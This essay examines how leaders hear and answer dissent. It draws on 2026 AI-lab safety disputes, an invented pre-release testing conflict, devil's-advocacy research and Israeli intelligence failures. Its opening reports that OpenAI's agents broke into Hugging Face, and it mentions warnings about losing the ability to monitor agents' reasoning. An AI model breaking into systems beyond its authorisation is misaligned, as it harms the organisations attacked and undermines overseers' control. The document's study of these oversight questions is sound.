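In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI had also paused some training in August. The letter may have contributed to both decisions, but the break-in was itself a strong reason for them.

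The break-in also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose dire warnings got lawmakers' attention. It is not clear that the warnings changed any company's plans.

Dismissals are harder to judge because the two sides disagree about why they happened. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

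OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. In a post printed in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason was her accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

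OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

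A congressman said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. "Whistleblower" may not be the right word, because an employee who talks to an evaluator as part of his job is not necessarily disclosing wrongdoing, and SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Korbak also says he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Those warnings would more likely be protected if he gave them to a superior and they described a specific danger on the scale the act requires.

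The three then wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and preserve its ability to monitor models. A research leader said OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, and the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But its promise to bring in assessors predated the letter, and it stood by the dismissals.

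*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's firings expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch founded AIWI and is not neutral, but the firings do show one such risk. OpenAI's remaining staff cannot tell what would get them fired, which may keep them quiet even if the dismissals were fair. Anyone who deals with an outside evaluator should ask for written rules on what they may share.

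Disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI has continued. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, which relays an Axios report of 24 November, describes researchers at both companies who wanted to limit access to advanced models or halt further training. Anthropic said it had delayed preparations for training a recent model so that it could improve security, but it is unclear whether staff objections influenced the delay.

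Wiblin thinks pressure from staff and the public has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved, partly because companies fear losing employees they need. That is plausible, especially when a thousand employees sign a letter. But he is campaigning for more of this pressure, and these cases offer little evidence that it has stopped or delayed a particular model.

### Ten days before a release

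Suppose the invented test team works for a large Californian developer that will offer its model to the public in ten days through its own servers. The team asks to run the new test, which takes three days. The leader refuses because she thinks the model saw the solution in training and because she needs the testers for the launch.

The team restates the leader's reason in writing that afternoon. The next day she confirms it and adds that a second customer would leave if the release slipped, so a delay would cost 20 instead of 10. This raises the action threshold from 12.5% to 25%. At its own estimate of 30%, the team now expects a net gain of only 4 from the delay, so it stops asking for one. It still wants the test, which is worth about 0.5 even at the leader's estimate of 5%, because a positive result would raise her estimate to about 30% and justify the delay.

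With eight days left, the team tells her that it is raising the test with her superior. It sends him one page with both estimates and her reason. He replies that he backs his managers, which does not answer the argument. The team then files with the company's safety panel, says that the test has to start at least three days before the release, and asks to present its case in person.

The panel meets with five days left and says no, because the testers had agreed that 8 break-ins in 20 runs would suggest a dangerous capability, and there were only 6. The panel has considered the question, and if the team had only its own estimate to offer, it should probably stop here. But one tester has noticed that the company, in its published framework, promises a further test whenever testers report that a score may be too low. The team had reported this because it stopped every run after an hour. So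 the team has a new complaint, that the company may be about to break its own rule.

The team files a noncompliance report the same day, sends it to the board's safety committee and calls a lawyer. It does not use the anonymous process, because everybody knows who objected and the first update could take a month. With three days left, the committee's chair replies that management has assured her the company is complying, but she does not mention the missing test. On the lawyer's advice, the team reports the possible violation to the attorney general and leaves out the attack routes. The law protects this report even if the team is wrong, as long as the team had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

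The attorney general's office does not reply in time, and the company releases the model. The team should probably not go to the press yet. Its estimate is only 30%, the company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and California's law would give the team little protection. The team asks the leader for the test again, and she agrees because the testers are no longer needed for the launch. If the result is negative, the team should tell everyone it wrote to, including the attorney general, that its estimate has fallen to 9%. If it is positive, the team can ask her to restrict access that day.

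If the company had planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not have withdrawn afterwards, the team should have gone to the superior, the panel and the board in the first two days, and to the attorney general as soon as it found the possible violation. A 30% estimate would still be weak grounds for a newspaper story, much weaker than a positive test that the company was hiding.

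## What leaders can do to hear dissent

The invented test team took its dispute as far as the attorney general. It could have skipped most of that effort if the leader had handled its first request better.

Organisations often try to make leaders hear objections by appointing a devil's advocate, who must argue against the favoured option regardless of personal belief. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to collect arguments against proposed saints, and abolished it in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it instead invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud and believed it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), thinks the Church was right to prefer a real critic, even though it decided that his argument was irrelevant.

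### Appointed critics and real ones

Early research favoured appointed critics. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that groups did better with either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative plan, than with unchallenged expert advice. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in 25 groups. Those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

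Schwenk's review compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with someone who really disagrees. In her first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and Nemeth had picked a case in which everyone would choose a low figure. The messages each person received were scripted. In some groups, all the others seemed to agree. In the rest, one of them argued for a high figure, using the same arguments whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as a response to the experimenter's request for a devil's advocate.

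Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their initial position, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. The other members knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that he or she disagreed with it, or did not know either way. What they knew made no difference. Only sincere dissent led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones. In the closest comparison, the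 sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate typed the same words and held the same belief, and everyone knew the belief was real. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked one of them to play devil's advocate.

Nemeth argues that people treat the exchange as a performance because they cannot persuade someone playing a role to change his position. That is plausible, but her experiments counted thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions, and a leader who has to decide soon may not need more solutions. The dissenter was also a stranger of equal rank typing at a keyboard, so the results do not show how a manager reacts to a subordinate who may be about to make her lose a customer.

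*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers who discussed a decision in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, while others had one member who preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far the groups looked only for information that supported their preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

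Genuine disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep investing in a losing course of action. The groups that cut back were those that disagreed at the start and also had a devil's advocate. This may be because the assigned role made dissent safer for the real minority, but the experiment did not test that.

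The evidence suggests looking for somebody who already disagrees before asking anyone to pretend to. The researchers found such people by asking participants for their preferences before the discussion, and a leader can do the same by email. If all the answers are alike, Schwenk's review still gives her some reason to appoint a critic. Nemeth's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes an investment firm that goes further. After choosing a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, then defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth considers this close to real dissent, though one firm's use of the method doesn't show that it works.

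### A devil's advocate for American intelligence

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, surprising both Israeli and American intelligence. Two days earlier, the American agencies had jointly judged a major war unlikely in the immediate future. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the attempt to prevent another such surprise.

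In June, Henry Kissinger asked William Colby to bring out alternative interpretations and to spare him consensus language. Colby became Director of Central Intelligence about a month before the war, and on 27 October he wrote to Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later argued that estimates would improve only if policymakers insisted, but Kissinger had insisted and still got a consensus. His request may have been too general, since he did not name a judgement for somebody to attack.

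In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists. He then suggested writing an artificial dissent for estimates that had passed unanimously year after year, and printing it, labeled as artificial, in an annex. His staff spent most of the year interviewing the managers who would have to work under such a system.

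The managers mostly disliked the devil's advocate role. One objection was that it pushes people towards extreme positions, because everybody knows they are acting. Nemeth concluded something similar from her experiments more than 20 years later. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a view that the agencies themselves had no reason to believe. Many thought that analysts should settle their differences while drafting. That would have taken less work than rewriting a finished paper, but it would also have left the job of challenging assessments to the same offices whose consensus had just failed.

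Some managers would have accepted a challenge when a mistake would have very serious consequences for the United States. This is a sensible limit, because a leader who demands a contrary case for every paper will soon get bad ones. But Graham's staff also noticed that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real effect. Colby's initiative ended without a decision. Marchio thinks its lessons helped bring about later efforts, including the Red Cell, a unit for alternative analysis that the Director of Central Intelligence set up after the September 2001 attacks.

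### Israel's warnings in 2023

Israel was caught by surprise again fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, when Hamas fighters from Gaza killed more than 1,000 people and took more than 200 hostage. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute, Hanauer and Connell (2024) compare this failure with the one in 1973, which Israel's Agranat Commission had examined. They argue that in both cases leaders held to a fixed idea of what the enemy wanted, and conclude that Israel's military intelligence had plenty of warning in 2023 but senior people ignored it. But those warnings concerned two different things and went to different readers.

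The Israeli army has confirmed that military intelligence sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four letters between March and July 2023 on how Israel's enemies saw its internal divisions (Israel Hayom, *IDF confirms Netanyahu got 4 strategic warnings prior to Oct. 7*, 2024). The country was split over his government's plan to curb the courts. Brigadier General Amit Saar, who headed the research division, wrote on 19 March and 16 July, each time about a week before a parliamentary vote on the plan (Firstpost, *IDF's intel official warned Netanyahu of security risks posed by judicial overhaul*). The Jerusalem Post quotes him as calling the crisis "acute, unprecedented", in a sentence he put in bold. He added that Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and Hamas saw it as a stage in Israel's collapse and as an opportunity.

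These warnings date from before the attack. Six months earlier, Israel Hayom's *IDF Intelligence Directorate sounds the alarm over eroding Israeli deterrence* (2023) described a similar memo and named Netanyahu, the defence minister and the national security adviser among the recipients. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, also wrote to Netanyahu a few weeks before the attack. He argued that Israel's enemies had noticed weaknesses in its military strength, its social cohesion and its relations with the United States, according to an Israeli television report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Weeks before Oct. 7, IDF chief warned Netanyahu*.

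Netanyahu's office denies that the four letters warned of an attack from Gaza. According to The Jerusalem Post, it told reporters that the letters mentioned Hamas twice, both times to say that Hamas did not want to attack Israel. This count seems to omit the sentence in which Saar listed Hamas among the enemies who saw an opportunity. Still, the office may well be right that the letters did not warn of an attack from Gaza. A press article that Grunberg quotes in *Moment* says Saar led the mistaken assessment that Hamas was weakened and deterred. He later accepted responsibility for not treating Hamas in Gaza as the main threat, according to *The Israeli intelligence officer who predicted the storm*.

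The army and the government are therefore answering different questions about the letters. Netanyahu knew that his intelligence officers thought Israel's enemies saw a chance to strike, but he did not learn from the letters that Hamas was about to attack. He had also tweeted that all the security services repeatedly reassured him until the war began, but he deleted the tweet and apologised, Israel National News reported.

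Netanyahu could have acted on the letters without knowing which enemy would attack, for example by raising readiness on every border. But they reached him just before votes on one of his main policies, and the most obvious response was to drop that policy. This gave him a reason to suspect them, much as some Americans in 1984 suspected that Britain was using the war scare to change Reagan's policy. His treatment of his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, is harder to justify. Netanyahu fired him in March for publicly calling for a pause in the policy, then put the dismissal on hold. The firing could have discouraged others from raising similar warnings.

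The other warnings were about Hamas. In late September or early October, a sergeant in military intelligence's Unit 8200, whom Hanauer and Connell call "V", emailed the intelligence chief of the army's Gaza Division and other senior intelligence officers. V wrote that Hamas had rehearsed an attack plan called "Jericho Wall" and had forces that could carry it out when ordered. It was "no longer a plan only on paper". V was sure that Hamas intended to attack but gave no date. A lieutenant colonel replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me". Soldiers watching the border also reported preparations. Hanauer and Connell think that a rigid hierarchy made officers especially quick to dismiss the women among the sentries and analysts.

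Saar's letters explained why an enemy might attack that year, and V's email described an enemy that was ready to. Together they would have been much more alarming than either was alone. But the recipients Hanauer and Connell list for V's email were intelligence officers, not ministers. Saar did write one more letter, an emergency warning to Netanyahu and the security cabinet of a possible attack. In an interview reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Could October 7 have been prevented?*, he said he had planned to send it after the holiday of Simchat Torah, which was the day Hamas attacked.

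The head of military intelligence, Major General Aharon Haliva, wrote ten days later that his organisation had failed to warn. Hanauer and Connell put more of the blame on leaders who would not listen. The disagreement is partly about whether an email to a division's intelligence officer counts as a warning. It does only if the officer could have done more than forward it, by moving troops or waking somebody who could.

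Leaders had also made contrary evidence harder to find. They thought Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank were more dangerous than Hamas, so officials moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. A low estimate of a threat can persist because fewer people are then looking for signs that it is wrong. When Hanauer and Connell wrote in September 2024, Netanyahu had refused to set up an independent national inquiry and the army was investigating itself, so the available accounts came mainly from people with reputations to defend.

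### What to do with an objection

The easiest precaution is for the leader to speak last. If she opens a meeting by explaining why the model is probably safe, anyone who disagrees has to contradict her in public. She can instead ask, "What is the best reason to think I'm wrong, and who here believes it?" Asking who believes it matters because Nemeth's evidence suggests that an argument does more good when the person making it believes it. Collecting views in writing beforehand also helps her know whom to call on if nobody answers.

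She should then meet that person, however junior. Every manager who passes an objection upwards shortens it, and may share the assumption it challenges. V's readers judged the email by their own theory of what Hamas wanted. A minister cannot read every sergeant's email, but he can ask the head of intelligence each month for the warning his staff argued about most, and then meet its author for 20 minutes. Managers may feel bypassed, so he should invite them too. The meeting lets the minister ask about what a summary would have left out, without giving the author's view special authority.

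If she still disagrees, she should answer in writing, whether or not a formal channel sets a deadline. The leader in the invented dispute could have sent this:

> I have read your page and decided to release the model on the 20th. You put the chance that it can break into a real network at 30%. I put it at 5%, because the weaknesses in your test were public and I think the model had seen the solution. I can't explain the two runs in which it took an unpublished route. If it breaks into a network with unpublished weaknesses, I will restrict access the same day. Please run that test in the week after the release, when I can spare the testers. If you think that is too late, take it to my superior and send me a copy.

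The team may still think the leader is wrong, but it does not have to guess at her reasons. She has admitted which evidence troubles her and said what would change her decision. She has also arranged for someone to check whether that happens, because otherwise her promise to reconsider would mean little. If she had promised to reconsider only after criminals had used the model, the harm would have occurred before she did so.

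A written answer can embarrass a leader later, which is presumably why many avoid giving one, but it can also protect her. If Netanyahu had replied to Saar in March 2023 that he took the danger to be from Iran and Hezbollah, not Gaza, Saar could have confirmed or corrected this at once. Instead, in May 2024, the army and the prime minister's office were disputing what the letters meant.

It is harder to agree in advance on what would reopen a question about an enemy's intentions. Israeli officers who believed that Hamas was deterred could have written down that a full rehearsal of "Jericho Wall" would make them reconsider. But armed groups also rehearse attacks that they never carry out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the officers put the chance of a large attack in the next few months at 2%, and that Hamas would certainly rehearse before an attack but would also rehearse in a quarter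 of the periods without one. A rehearsal would then raise the chance to about 7.5%. The lieutenant colonel could still have called an attack unlikely, but not imaginary, and the increase might have justified keeping more soldiers near the border over a holiday.

### Judging the decision afterwards

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. This hindsight bias makes nearly every rejected warning before a disaster look obviously right. To judge the lieutenant colonel fairly, one would have to know how many other alarming emails about Gaza he had received in the previous few years, and how many of those were false alarms.

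Inquiries make the bias worse because governments set them up after disasters. If investigators study only cases where the danger proved real, every rejected warning they find will have been correct. An organisation can reduce the problem by reviewing a sample of disputes every year, including those after which nothing happened. The reviewers should get a file that stops on the day of the decision, so that they don't know the outcome, which depends partly on luck. They can then check whether the objection reached somebody with the power to act, whether that person described it accurately and gave a reason for rejecting it, and whether anyone considered a cheap precaution.

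Reviewers should score the forecasts separately. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the danger was real, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If the model does have the dangerous capability, the team's 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, and the leader's 5% scores about 0.90. If it does not, the team scores 0.09 and the leader almost 0. In a single case, the better score just goes to whoever was closer to what happened, so reviewers need a record of forecasts across multiple cases.

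Suppose the team and the leader have had 20 such disputes, with the team always putting the probability of danger at 30% and the leader at 5%. As before, a delay costs 10 and prevents 80 of the loss if the danger is real.

| Dangers that proved real | Team's average score | Leader's average score | Net gain from delaying all 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −40 |
| 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 40 |
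| 4 of 20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 120 |

If three of the dangers were real, the leader was the slightly better forecaster, but the team gave the better advice. The score weighs false alarms and misses equally, but they cost the company different amounts. Each needless delay costs 10, while releasing a dangerous model without a delay costs 70 more than delaying it. The team's 17 false alarms would have cost 170 in total, and the leader's three misses would have cost 210. A review that counted only one kind of error would make either the leader look reckless or the team look hysterical.

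The table also shows the risk of judging anyone quickly. One more or one fewer real danger in 20 disputes changes who forecast better or whether the delays were worthwhile, and few teams have 20 comparable disputes in a year. The record also has to include the models the company delayed. Testers should run the new test on those models too, because otherwise nobody will find out which delays were unnecessary.
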